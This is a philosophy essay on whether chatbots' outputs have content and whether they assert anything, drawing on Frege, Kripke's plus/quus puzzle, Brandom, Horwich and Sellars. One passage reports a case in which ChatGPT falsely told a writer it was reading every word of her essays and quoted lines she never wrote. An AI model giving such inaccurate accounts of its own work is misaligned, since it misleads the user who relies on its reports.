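# Do language models assert anything? Meaning, rules and the recognition of norms

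## Content, assertion and the argument against language models

Philosophers of language disagree about whether a chatbot makes a statement when a user asks for the capital of Spain and it answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Most people would take the answer for a true statement. Chatbots run on large language models, which generate text by calculating what is likely to come next. Some long-established theories hold that words mean something only when their speaker intends to communicate, or recognises rules for using them, and it is far from clear that a language model does either. If the theories are right and models do neither, the chatbot's answer looks like an English sentence but means nothing.

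There are two questions in dispute here, and their answers can differ. The first is whether the string this chatbot produced on this occasion means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and so can be true or false. The second is whether the chatbot asserted that content, putting it forward as true the way a guide does when telling a tourist. Stone and Stojnić (2026) use the Madrid exchange as an example in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that the sentence has its ordinary meaning, and they deliberately leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by it.

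The way companies make chatbots bears on both disputes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two main stages. In pre-training, a neural network processes trillions of words of text and code, predicting each next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors. The resulting network continues text plausibly but converses poorly. After a question about Spain's capital, it might well produce more quiz questions. Fine-tuning then trains the network on example dialogues, and after that on human judgements, with people ranking alternative responses and developers adjusting the weights towards the kind that people prefer. Companies also write guidelines for the chatbot's behaviour, such as being honest and avoiding harm. They use these to decide which responses to reward, and often place written instructions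 in front of each conversation, but no one enters a rule for a word such as "capital" at any stage.

### Content and force

Content is what a sentence expresses. Force is what a speaker does with that content, such as asserting it, asking about it or supposing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry credits the distinction to the logician Gottlob Frege, who drew attention to conditional sentences. Someone who asserts "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the ministries are there" has not asserted that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Yet "Madrid is the capital of Spain" must have the same content within the conditional as it has on its own, or nobody could combine the two sentences to conclude that the ministries are there.

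A microphone test illustrates the same point without the logic. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that a person can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" meaningfully to test a microphone without asserting anything. Suppose a sound engineer uses the sentence about Madrid. She has said something true in English, but she has told nobody anything, and if she had said "Barcelona" instead, it would be odd to accuse her of a mistake about Spain. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which examines how language models handle sentences like "It is raining but I don't believe it", groups reading aloud, quoting, acting a part and reciting with the microphone test. The speaker does not present the content as her own claim in any of these cases.

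Waves might also, by chance, leave marks in the sand in the shape of the same sentence. Stone and Stojnić hold that a wave does not even produce words. The chatbot's answer might resemble the guide's remark, the engineer's test or the marks in the sand. On the argument against language models, it resembles the marks. Many who reject that argument could still compare it to the engineer's test. The comparison is imperfect because the engineer could assert the sentence whenever she liked, and a chatbot may be unable to.

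Not everyone accepts a clean separation between content and force. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes a disagreement between the philosophers Scott Soames and Peter Hanks over predication, the act of ascribing a property to a thing. Soames holds that one can ascribe a property without taking a stand on whether the thing has it, as when one merely imagines a red ball. Hanks holds that ascribing a property already involves taking a stand, so anything with the content that Madrid is the capital would involve a stand on whether it is. Hanks then has to explain conditionals, since a speaker who uses one takes no stand on the "if" clause. The need for this explanation seems a good reason to keep content and force apart here, at least as a working assumption.

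### Four accounts of assertion

Cappelen and Dever sort existing accounts of what turns a content into an assertion by whether they appeal to norms, effects, causes or commitments.

Norm accounts define assertion as the speech act subject to a particular rule. Timothy Williamson proposed that one must assert something only if one knows it; rival versions replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that an assertion must be subject to the rule but need not obey it. A lie, for example, breaks the rule but is still an assertion. A chatbot that always answers correctly might therefore assert nothing, if the rule does not apply to it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that the rule applies only to speakers who can be made to suffer a penalty for breaking it.

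Effect-based accounts explain assertion by what it does to a conversation. They usually start from Robert Stalnaker's model, in which an assertion that hearers accept adds its content to the common ground, the stock of things that everyone in the conversation takes for granted. A chatbot's answers can have this effect. A user who reads the answer about Madrid and then asks for hotels "there" has added it to the common ground. But the effect is not enough to make an utterance an assertion, since supposing something for the sake of argument has the same effect, and Stalnaker did not offer his model as a definition of assertion.

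Other philosophers explain assertion by what produces the utterance. For Frege an assertion was the outward sign of a judgement, and later writers speak of expressing a belief. A more demanding version adapts Paul Grice's theory of meaning. The speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of it. To assert anything on these accounts, a chatbot would need beliefs, or intentions about what the user will believe. Stone and Stojnić doubt that it has such intentions. Fine-tuning commonly relies on a reward model, a program that scores possible replies by how well human raters would like them, and nothing guarantees that these scores consistently favour replies that convey one particular proposition. The scores also reflect the pooled preferences of paid raters, not the beliefs of the person now asking about Spain. This objection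 is serious, but it relies heavily on the training objective, and Millière and Buckner warn that the objective that shaped a network does not completely describe what the network does.

Commitment accounts treat asserting as taking on a responsibility. C. S. Peirce compared it to exposing oneself to penalties if the claim proves false. Robert Brandom holds that a speaker who asserts something must defend it against fair challenges, and also authorises hearers to claim whatever follows from it. On these accounts, a chatbot can assert something only if it can take on such a responsibility. Williams and Bayne point out that advanced chatbots already explain, defend and retract their answers to an impressive degree, which no thermometer or recorded message does. It is harder to say whether chatbots that do this bear a responsibility or only behave as someone who bore one would.

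Whether chatbots assert anything therefore depends largely on which family of accounts we choose. They assert things constantly if assertion is defined only by its effects, but may never do so if it requires Grice's nested intentions.

### Following a rule and merely conforming to one

The argument against language models depends on what it takes for a rule to govern what someone does. A lorry that cannot exceed 90 kilometres an hour conforms to a speed limit of 90, because conforming to a rule only means behaving as it requires, for whatever reason. A driver who sees the sign and slows down also follows the rule, meaning that she behaves as it requires because she in some sense recognises it. Much of the dispute about chatbots is over what this recognition involves.

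Some rules regulate an activity that would exist without them, such as a ban on telephones at dinner. Constitutive rules make possible the activity they govern. John Searle's example is checkmate, which the rules of chess define as an attack on the king that no move can stop. Without those rules, there would be no checkmate. Many philosophers think that the norm of assertion is constitutive in this way, and some think the same of the rules that give words their meanings.

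Chess is also a problem for the view that playing by constitutive rules requires following them. Stone and Stojnić note that a chess program does not intentionally follow the rules of chess, yet we are still entitled to treat its outputs as moves. They take this to show that acting in accord with the conventions is enough. But twigs that fell onto a chequered floor in the pattern of a famous endgame would also conform, and nobody would call that chess. The chess program may show a little less than they claim, because it operates within a practice sustained by human players and programmers, who do follow the rules.

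Rules for words are also distinct from norms of assertion. A liar who tells a tourist that Barcelona is the capital of Spain breaks the norm of assertion but follows the rule for the word "capital", which is why the lie works. An argument that norms of assertion do not bind chatbots would therefore not settle whether their words have content.

People who disagree about whether a model means anything are often disagreeing about where to look. A behavioural criterion looks only at what a speaker does and is disposed to do. Having answered "Madrid", does the chatbot also deny that the capital is Barcelona, and does it withdraw a wrong answer when a user corrects it? An inner-state criterion looks for the beliefs, intentions or representations that produce the words. The two can come apart. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic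 store of ready-made exchanges. It would do well on the behavioural criterion and badly on the other. (Language models are not literally like this, since, as Millière and Buckner note, they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.)

A social-standing criterion for assertion concerns whether others hold, and may rightly hold, the speaker to commitments. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, defends such a criterion, drawing on Brandom's idea of scorekeeping, the way speakers track what each of them is committed and entitled to. On his account, to undertake a commitment is to stand in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. In exchanges with chatbots, only the human stands in such a practice, though he allows that future institutions might give an artificial system the standing it now lacks. He calls his criterion positional and writes that "no behavioral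 evidence can satisfy" it. It follows, as he intends, that no benchmark result or better model could count against it. Experiments on models cannot support it either, so the case for it has to be entirely philosophical.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the opposite position in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and argue that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They treat what users observe as good evidence of a mind, but do not reduce meaning to behaviour. Still, they would let such observations settle a question that Fenoglio thinks no observation of the system could settle.

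### The argument in four steps

Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), comes close to stating the argument outright. According to widely accepted views about what gives words their meaning, he writes, the outputs of chatbots should be meaningless, because the systems have no communicative intentions and do not follow linguistic conventions. The part about conventions can be spelled out like this:

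1. An utterance has content only if rules govern it.
2. Rules govern an utterance only if its speaker recognises them.
3. Language models recognise no rules.
4. So the outputs of language models have no content, and what has no content asserts nothing.

Stone and Stojnić present a similar argument as a puzzle about intentions. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, it is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. The two problems have the same structure, but an answer to one need not resolve the other, because a model might recognise rules in some modest way without having any intentions about what goes on in a user's mind.

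The four-step argument is valid if "recognises" means the same in (2) and (3), but it is hard to find a single meaning that makes both steps plausible. If recognising a rule means being able to state it and reflect on it, (3) has some plausibility for the rules of word use, though chatbots can state many rules of grammar. But (2) would then imply that small children and many adults do not speak meaningfully. If recognising a rule means only that correction changes what one does, (2) becomes more plausible but (3) much less so, since fine-tuning consists largely of correction. A defender of the argument needs a sense of "recognises" that applies to small children but not to language models.

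Defeating the argument would show only that it gives no reason to deny content to the chatbot's answer. It would not settle whether the chatbot asserts anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists many authors who think that chatbots do assert, but argues that present-day models cannot, and uses that conclusion to question whether they grasp the meanings of their words. Step (4) goes in nearly the opposite direction, from missing content to missing assertion.

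Some people accept the conclusion. In the "stochastic parrots" paper of 2021, Emily Bender and her colleagues held that the meaning readers find in such text is an illusion that comes from their own skill with language. Stone and Stojnić illustrate a difficulty for this view with a case from June 2025. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that she had never written. The obvious complaint is that these replies were false, and only something with content can be false. A sceptic can instead say that the program produced text which readers are prone to take as false claims. This rephrasing is clumsy but not necessarily wrong. The case shows how much the ordinary criticism of chatbots relies on treating their words as meaningful, and it puts the burden of explanation on those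 who deny that they are.

Defenders of language models have most reason to attack premise (3). On Cappelen and Dever's view, a system that uses language meaningfully and has beliefs and desires would presumably have whatever recognition speakers need. A more cautious critic could say that training by human judgement makes a model sensitive to the difference between correct and incorrect use, and that this sensitivity is recognition enough. Fenoglio would reply that this sensitivity is a causal fact about the system and does not give it a place in a practice of mutual criticism.

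Premise (2) could be false even if models recognise no rules. Stone and Stojnić reject its counterpart about intentions, using examples of human communication. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz. A doctor texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", having meant the message for a child at school, and the nurse who then carries out a test can fairly claim to have followed instructions. In both cases the words keep their meaning even though the speaker intended something else. The examples show that a speaker can say something without intending each word to mean what it does. But both speakers know English, so the examples don't show that a speaker who recognised no rules could still say something.

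Critics of (2) try to close that gap by appealing to other people. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's proposal that a model's words can refer to things because of the model's place in the community that produced its training text. "Madrid" in the chatbot's answer would then name the city for much the same reason that it does when a schoolchild who has never been there uses the word. Rules that people recognise could still govern the word, but the speaker would not have to recognise them.

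The remaining premise, (1), is not specific to machines. Its best-known support is Saul Kripke's puzzle about whether anything in a person's past use of "plus" settles that she meant addition rather than "quus", a deviant function that gives the same answers in every case she has met so far. Opponents think that causal links to the world, or a word's role in reasoning, can fix content without any rule. Given what "capital" means, "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" is false, but they think whether anyone ought to avoid saying it is a separate question.

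## Why meaning is thought to depend on rules, and the case against

Kripke set out his puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Wittgenstein had worried about cases like a pupil who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the pupil's rule is "add 2", 12 should come next and 13 would be a mistake. But some other rule produces the same five numbers and then 13, and it is hard to say what makes "add 2" the rule the pupil was following. Kripke asked the same question about words.

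The puzzle bears on premise (1), that an utterance has content only if rules govern it. The premise has strong support if the puzzle can be solved only by bringing in rules about what people ought to say, but it loses much of its appeal if the puzzle can be solved without them or if they don't help.

### Plus and quus

Consider a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone is in her position with respect to some larger number, since nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5 if she wanted to stay faithful to what she has always meant by "plus". On his story she has always meant quus:

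x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that "125" is correct in two ways. It is the sum of 68 and 57, and it is the right reply for someone who means addition by "plus". The sceptic disputes only the second claim. He also allows that she remembers everything perfectly and has access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. Kripke thinks the sceptic's suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about her ought to make it false. If no fact made it true that she meant addition in the past, none makes it true now.

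The problem is clearest in arithmetic, but it applies to other words too. Every correct use of "capital" so far also fits a rule on which the word applies to capitals until the end of this century and to second-largest cities after that. If that were the rule, "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" would become true next century without anyone changing what they meant.

Her past answers don't settle which function she meant, since they fit both. She might say that she learned a procedure and not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps, pushes them together and counts the result. Kripke replies that the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as he reinterpreted "plus". Perhaps by "count" she has always meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more things in it, in which case the result is 5. She could explain "count" in other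 words, but the sceptic can reinterpret those as well.

A feeling would not settle which answer is right either. If she had a special kind of headache whenever she thought of the plus sign, she could not work out from the headache whether to say 125 or 5. Even a mental picture of two heaps merging would not be enough, because she could apply the picture in more than one way and would need something else to determine which way was right.

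Philosophers have paid most attention to the idea that she means addition because she is disposed to answer with the sum, even in cases nobody has yet put to her. This deals with the original example, because she would have said 125 if someone had asked her last week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems that Kripke's sceptic raises for this idea.

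Her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, so she is not disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions extend to situations that will never arise. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, while the woman would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody takes this to show that she has the potential to be world champion.

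People also make systematic mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong, but if his dispositions fix what he means, he means some other function and 28 is right. The natural reply is to count only the dispositions he has in good conditions, when he is sober and rested. Jared Warren's careful version also requires the share of answers other than the sum to shrink towards zero as the number of queries grows. But good conditions have to guarantee answers that are right given what the speaker means, and it is hard to see how anyone could describe such conditions without already saying that the speaker means addition.

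The third problem is that a disposition concerns what she will say, whereas Kripke holds that her meaning addition bears on what she *should* say. He writes that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive".

So the sceptic demands a fact that fixes what the woman means, and he also demands that this fact show what she ought to answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these closely connected demands as two aspects of one challenge, but it matters whether the first can be met without the second. The problems about large numbers and about mistakes both concern the first demand, which almost everyone accepts, since whatever makes "plus" mean addition must pick out addition. Philosophers disagree about the second. Someone who solved those two problems would have explained how "plus" comes to mean addition, and might reasonably ask why the explanation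 must also show what the woman ought to answer.

Another answer Kripke considered is that the woman is like a machine that embodies the addition function. But real machines have limited capacity and sometimes break down. We judge which of a calculator's outputs are malfunctions by what its designer intended, so the machine's meaning comes from somebody else. This answer helps even less with a language model than with a person, because nobody designed a rule for "plus" into it.

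David Lewis appealed to the functions themselves. Quadding, unlike adding, involves doing something different when the numbers get big, so quaddition is less eligible as a meaning, "worse by a disjunction". Critics object that it is unclear what makes one mathematical function more natural than another, and that we know what we mean without working out which hypothesis about us is simplest. The second objection seems weaker because it concerns how the woman knows what she means. Lewis could be right about what determines her meaning and still need to explain how she knows it.

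A philosopher can also refuse the request for a more basic fact. Meaning addition by "plus" may be a state of its own kind, which cannot be described in other terms. Kripke found this reply desperate. John McDowell and others think the real mistake came earlier, in assuming that understanding a word always involves interpreting it. They may be right, but this gives little help with chatbots, because saying that meaning is irreducible does not by itself tell us how to recognise it in a new kind of thing.

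### The community's verdict

Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means addition. He instead describes when other people are entitled to say that she does. They may say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for easy sums, and if her wrong answers are recognisable slips, such as forgetting to carry, rather than bizarre answers like 5. Talking this way is useful. A customer who wants five apples, for example, would like to know whether the grocer will use numbers as he does.

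Wright (1984) holds that, where objective meaning is concerned, the community is no better off than the individual. One reason to think so is that all the sums human beings have ever done form a finite list, just as one person's do, and some quus-like function fits the whole list. Kripke can reply that he never offered communal agreement as the missing fact. But then his proposal gives conditions for using the sentence "she means addition by 'plus'", and the sceptic can ask what makes those the conditions for using it, rather than deviant ones that diverge next year.

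The proposal is also awkward for those who would use it against machines. Fenoglio draws on Kripke when he says that a machine can generate sequences that match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. In his view, the machine falls short because, again, it has no place in a practice of mutual criticism, which requires more than agreement. But a chatbot whose sums match ours, with only ordinary slips, would seem to pass the test of agreement as Kripke words it. We would need a further reason to exclude it from the community, and although there may be one, the plus and quus example does not provide it.

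### Stated rules and bare regularities

Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that two familiar accounts of rules both fail. On one account, following a rule means consulting a stated instruction, such as the rough one "Call a city the capital of a country if the government sits there." But anyone who consults this instruction has to apply the words "the government sits there" correctly. If that means consulting another instruction, the same problem arises again, and nobody could ever start following a rule. So at some point people must be able to follow a rule correctly without consulting an instruction.

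Wilfrid Sellars saw a similar problem in how children learn a first language. If a child had to understand the rules of a language before using it, the child would already need another language to understand them in (recounted in Janović and Babič, 2026, *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*).

The opposite picture identifies rules with patterns in what people do. This avoids the regress but makes mistakes impossible to define. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) gives the usual objection that any finite string of performances is consistent with infinitely many norms. Suppose a quiz contestant names the capitals of Spain, France, Italy and Australia as Madrid, Paris, Rome and Sydney. The last answer breaks the pattern of naming capitals but fits the pattern of naming capitals in Europe and famous harbour cities elsewhere. From the pattern of answers alone, we can't tell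 which pattern she has broken, if any.

Brandom concludes that the rules must be implicit in a practice, in how speakers treat one another's performances as right or wrong. His critics ask whether treating something as wrong is just more behaviour, which would again fit many norms. W. V. Quine worried more generally that if a rule is only implicit in what speakers do, calling it a rule risks being "an idle label" that explains nothing.

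Brandom's argument shows what the rules of language cannot be, if there are any, but not that there are any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) mentions Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss's reading of the later Wittgenstein, on which he concluded that meaningful speech is not guided by rules at all. Such a view still needs an account of mistakes.

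Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the problem of finite behaviour to language models. A model's training text corresponds to the woman's past sums. Success on a test, even one made of unfamiliar examples, only lengthens the finite list and does not establish that the model acquired the rule. They consider the reply that training gives a model something like a disposition, which applies to new cases, but they ask, as Kripke did, what shows that it is a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. In their experiments on addition, models were almost perfect on numbers up to the length they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

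The collapse is real evidence that those models had not learned a general procedure. But it is ordinary evidence, of the kind a teacher gets by setting a harder sum, and it has little to do with Kripke's sceptic. He would be just as unmoved by a model that never collapsed, and he says the same things about people, who also learned to add from finitely many examples. Barman and colleagues write that Kripke's argument gives us reason not to expect rule-following from a model trained on finite use. If that were a good inference, it would apply equally to schoolchildren. Their point about evaluation survives without it, since a test that stays close to the training examples may well mistake a narrow regularity for a general one. (They also note a real difference in circumstances: an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a test is a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases.)

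### From correct use to obligation

Normativism about meaning is the view that facts about meaning are, or entail, facts about how words ought to be used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the topic distinguishes two versions. In the first, words have meaning because rules govern their use. In the second, norms for using words follow from their meaning, whatever gives them that meaning.

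The argument against language models needs the first version. Suppose that "oughts" merely follow from meaning. Then a model's words might have content for some quite unrelated reason, such as causal links to the world, and the "oughts" would come along afterwards whether or not the model recognised them. Premise (1) would be true after a fashion, because there would be no content without norms. But premise (2), that rules govern an utterance only if its speaker recognises them, would have lost its motivation. Kripke's remarks about what the woman should answer are of the second kind, and so is the best-known argument for normativism, which Boghossian gave in 1989. It has one step:

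If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

So if "green" means green for a speaker, she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green.

Nobody disputes the first line, but Anandi Hattiangadi, and Glüer and Wikforss, deny that the second follows from it. People can use "correct" to express approval, or just to sort applications of a word into true and false. Someone can sort pebbles by whether they weigh more than a kilogram without implying that anybody should pick up the heavy ones. If "correct" in the first line means only "true", then a person who calls a red tomato green has said something false, but it doesn't follow that she has done something she ought not to do.

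The second line also has its own problem, because nobody can apply "green" to every green thing, and it is odd to be obliged to do the impossible. Daniel Whiting tried the weaker principle that one ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green. Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi pointed out that, on one natural reading, this restricts speakers very little. If the thing is red, it follows only that one has no duty to call it green, so one is still free to do so. Whiting then replaced the duty with a permission, so that a speaker *may* apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. This avoids both problems but still relies on the step from correctness to a norm.

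Hattiangadi argues that if neither a speaker nor her audience cares whether what she says is true, she seems to have no obligation to apply "green" correctly. A real obligation, such as the duty to keep a promise, does not lapse when one stops wanting to fulfil it. Whiting replies that the careless speaker still violates a semantic obligation, though not a serious one. But any obligation she violates may come from the norm of assertion. The liar who misled a tourist about Spain's capital broke that norm while following the rules for her words, so even a proof that assertion is essentially normative would not support premise (1).

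Opponents of normativism can still explain why we usually feel that we ought to use words in the standard way. Someone who wants the tourist to reach Madrid should not say "Barcelona", but this is advice about how to achieve an aim. Facts about the weather support the same kind of advice for anyone who wants to stay dry, without anyone concluding that the weather is normative.

Some normativists reply that "correct" is always a term of assessment. In an example they borrow from Gideon Rosen, calling a performance of the *Moonlight Sonata* correct does more than report which notes the pianist played. It says that the performance has whatever makes performances of that piece correct. Glüer and Wikforss answer that dictionaries list both a normative and a non-normative use of the word. Both uses would also sort applications of "green" identically, so the normativist has to explain why a theory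 of meaning needs the normative one. This seems right, and it seriously weakens the one-step argument.

Alan Millar has a better reply, which starts by distinguishing getting the world wrong from getting a word wrong. Someone who mistakes a red tomato for a green one in bad light and says "green" has used the word in accordance with its meaning. Someone who thinks "arcane" means ancient and calls a Roman road arcane has not, even if the road is also obscure. On Millar's view, to use a word with its meaning is to take part in a practice, and anyone who does so is committed to changing their use if they find that it does not fit the practice. He does not say that anyone ought to take part. An opponent will say that a person who regularly uses "arcane" for ancient things simply means ancient by it. That can be true of her private vocabulary, but most people who discover such a slip say that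 they had the word wrong rather than defend their private vocabulary.

Other normativists give up part of the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, Allan Gibbard holds that the concept of meaning is normative but the property is not. If he is right, calling a chatbot's sentence meaningful might involve a judgement about how to use words, but it would not require anything normative in the chatbot. Hannah Ginsborg keeps the norm but simplifies it. On her view, a speaker means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in a certain way and takes those uses to be appropriate, which she can do without first grasping a rule. This attitude is supposed to distinguish the speaker from a parrot. Alexander Miller objects that we can hardly make sense of the attitude unless the speaker already takes the word to have a meaning.

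### Horwich's alternative

Undermining an argument for normativism does not refute the more ambitious claim that rules create meaning. A believable account of meaning that leaves rules out would help to refute it. Paul Horwich offers one, and Janović and Babič chose it for their study of chatbots because it tries to explain meaning without using norms or other facts about meaning.

Horwich says that a word's meaning comes from whatever explains its overall use, which he takes to be a law about which sentences containing the word people regularly accept, and in which circumstances. Part of the law for "red" is that people tend to accept "That is red" in front of a surface that reflects light of certain wavelengths. Other laws cover inferences from one sentence to another. Like the gas laws, these laws are idealised and describe what happens when nothing interferes. Experts' use of a word counts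 for more than other people's. A speaker means what the rest of the community means by a word if the same law explains her use of it. She does not need to be able to state the law, or to have any particular thought or feeling when she speaks.

The account would be circular if accepting a sentence meant understanding it and judging it true, so Horwich explains acceptance by the sentence's role in someone's reasoning and behaviour. He also allows for norms. We have good reasons to use words as others do, because it helps us get what we want, but these reasons depend on what words mean and do not help create that meaning. He compares other cases in which a non-normative fact has implications for what one should do.

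Kripke's sceptic will ask why an idealised law about "plus" makes it mean addition. Idealising means ignoring some of what people do, and we seem to need to know what they mean before we can say which of their answers to ignore. Horwich replies that the sceptic asks for too much, because we should not expect to read off from a word's use which things it is true of. He holds that there is nothing more to "green" being true of green things than its meaning green, so a pattern of use that gives it that meaning is enough.

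Many people will feel that this avoids the question, but the normativist is hardly in a stronger position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following notes that if we describe speakers as approving of some noises and disapproving of others, without saying what the noises mean, the pattern still seems to fit more than one interpretation. Adding "ought" to the description does not stop the sceptic from asking whether a speaker ought to give the sum or the quum. The puzzle about plus and quus is therefore a poor reason to prefer normativism to Horwich's view. If anything favours normativism, it is the ordinary experience of getting a word wrong and correcting oneself.

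### Systems that only display regularities

On Horwich's theory, a language model's lack of rules doesn't prevent it from meaning something. Janović and Babič distinguish between knowing a rule and applying it, following a rule without knowing it, and merely behaving as if one followed a rule, as the Earth does with the law of gravity. Human speakers mostly follow the rules of their language without knowing them. Janović and Babič think a chatbot's use of words matches typical human use so closely that, at first sight, it also follows these rules without knowing them.

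Janović and Babič hesitate over self-correction. Horwich suggested in later work that someone who follows a rule implicitly will sometimes act against a first inclination that departs from it, whereas Janović and Babič say that a chatbot revises its output only when a user prompts it to. This was a fair description of earlier chatbots, but current ones often work through a problem in writing before they reply and drop wrong steps without being told. Horwich was also unsure whether following a rule requires self-correction.

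The content of Horwich's laws poses a more serious obstacle. If the law for "red" includes a response to red surfaces, a model that has processed only text cannot satisfy that part of it. It might satisfy the law for "and", which concerns only inferences from some sentences to others. So Horwich's theory may imply different answers for different words, and a different answer for "red" when a model takes images as well as text, as many now do.

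If rules create meaning, as some normativists think, then a system that displays only regularities does not give its own words content. Rules that other people recognise may still govern those words, a possibility already raised against premise (2). Some normativists think the rules of language apply to speakers in the way that a state's laws apply even to citizens who have never accepted them. Normativists who hold that each speaker must follow the rules cannot say this, and must also explain what following a rule consists in.

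Hattiangadi opposes normativism but also denies that chatbots' outputs have meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a speaker's intentions fix what words mean on a given occasion, and that models lack the right kind of intentions. In "A bat is stuck in the window", "bat" could refer to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A speaker who believes she has seen the animal says something about the animal, even if her listeners can all see that the thing is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word, because any string of marks could belong to indefinitely many possible languages and something has to connect the speaker to one of them. The intentions can be implicit, so a child can have them without having the concept of a convention. They say that the meaning readers find in a chatbot's answer is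 "ersatz meaning", which depends on pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer.

Part of their case is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word means the animal or the bat used in cricket. This is true only where the word enters the network. Later layers combine each word's vector with information from the words around it, so "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. This removes one of their reasons for thinking that a model could not intend to refer to an animal, though it does not show that the model does.

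They also argue that conforming to the right patterns of inference is not enough to give even "and" its meaning. Anyone who uses the word properly will infer a conjunction from its two sentences, and either sentence from the conjunction. An electronic component that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high has the same structure, but it does not mean "and" by anything. So a model's use of "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins already mean something. As in Kripke's puzzle, the structure fits several interpretations and does not determine which is correct, and it does not matter what sort of thing has the structure. Circuits of nerve cells can satisfy the same table of inputs and outputs, so the argument can count against models in particular only if there is some other reason to think that their sentences mean nothing.

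## What it is to recognise a rule

According to premise (2), rules govern an utterance only if its speaker recognises them. Philosophers who explain meaning by rules or conventions disagree about what this recognition requires. Hardly any think the speaker must be able to state the rule, because the regress of rules makes that requirement untenable. Some require only that other people have trained her properly, and some only that she answer for what she says. David Lewis does without rules and requires instead that she have beliefs about other speakers.

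An example in Reiland's *Meaningfulness, Conventions, and Rules* (2025) suggests that a speaker has to recognise something. "Lumi on valge" is Estonian for "Snow is white". Someone who knows no Estonian can read the words aloud, but Reiland denies that she has thereby spoken Estonian or said anything about snow. She has not used the sentence with the meaning it has in Estonian. The example supports a modest version of premise (2), because the reader lacks any idea of what the words mean. It does not settle what having such an idea consists in. A chatbot that produced the same sentence could translate it and answer questions about it in Estonian, so it is at least not in the reader's position.

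### Sellars on patterns and trainers

If a child cannot learn a language by first understanding its rules, she must come to conform to them in some other way. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, explained how this could happen without being an accident. He described pattern-governed behaviour, which shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to produce it and weakened the tendency to depart from it, not because those who behave that way intend it. Natural selection produced the so-called language of bees in this way. Parents shape a child's speech on purpose. They know the rules of English, so they encourage her when she says "red" in front of a tomato and correct her when she says it in front of a lime.

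Such a child does more than conform to the rule for "red", since the rule helps to explain what she does. But she does not yet follow it, because only her parents recognise it. Likewise, if a mechanic fitted the lorry's speed limiter because of the law, the law helps to explain the lorry's speed, though the lorry recognises nothing.

Sellars distinguishes two kinds of rule. An "ought-to-do" requires someone to perform an action, and only someone who grasps it can obey it. An "ought-to-be" specifies how something should be, and that thing need not grasp the rule. For example, a clock ought to show the right time, but its owner has to wind it. People ought to feel sorrow for a bereaved friend, although nobody can feel sorrow by deciding to. It is also an ought-to-be that a child should respond to red things with "This is red". Her parents infer from this an ought-to-do for themselves, which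 is to take whatever steps are likely to make her respond that way.

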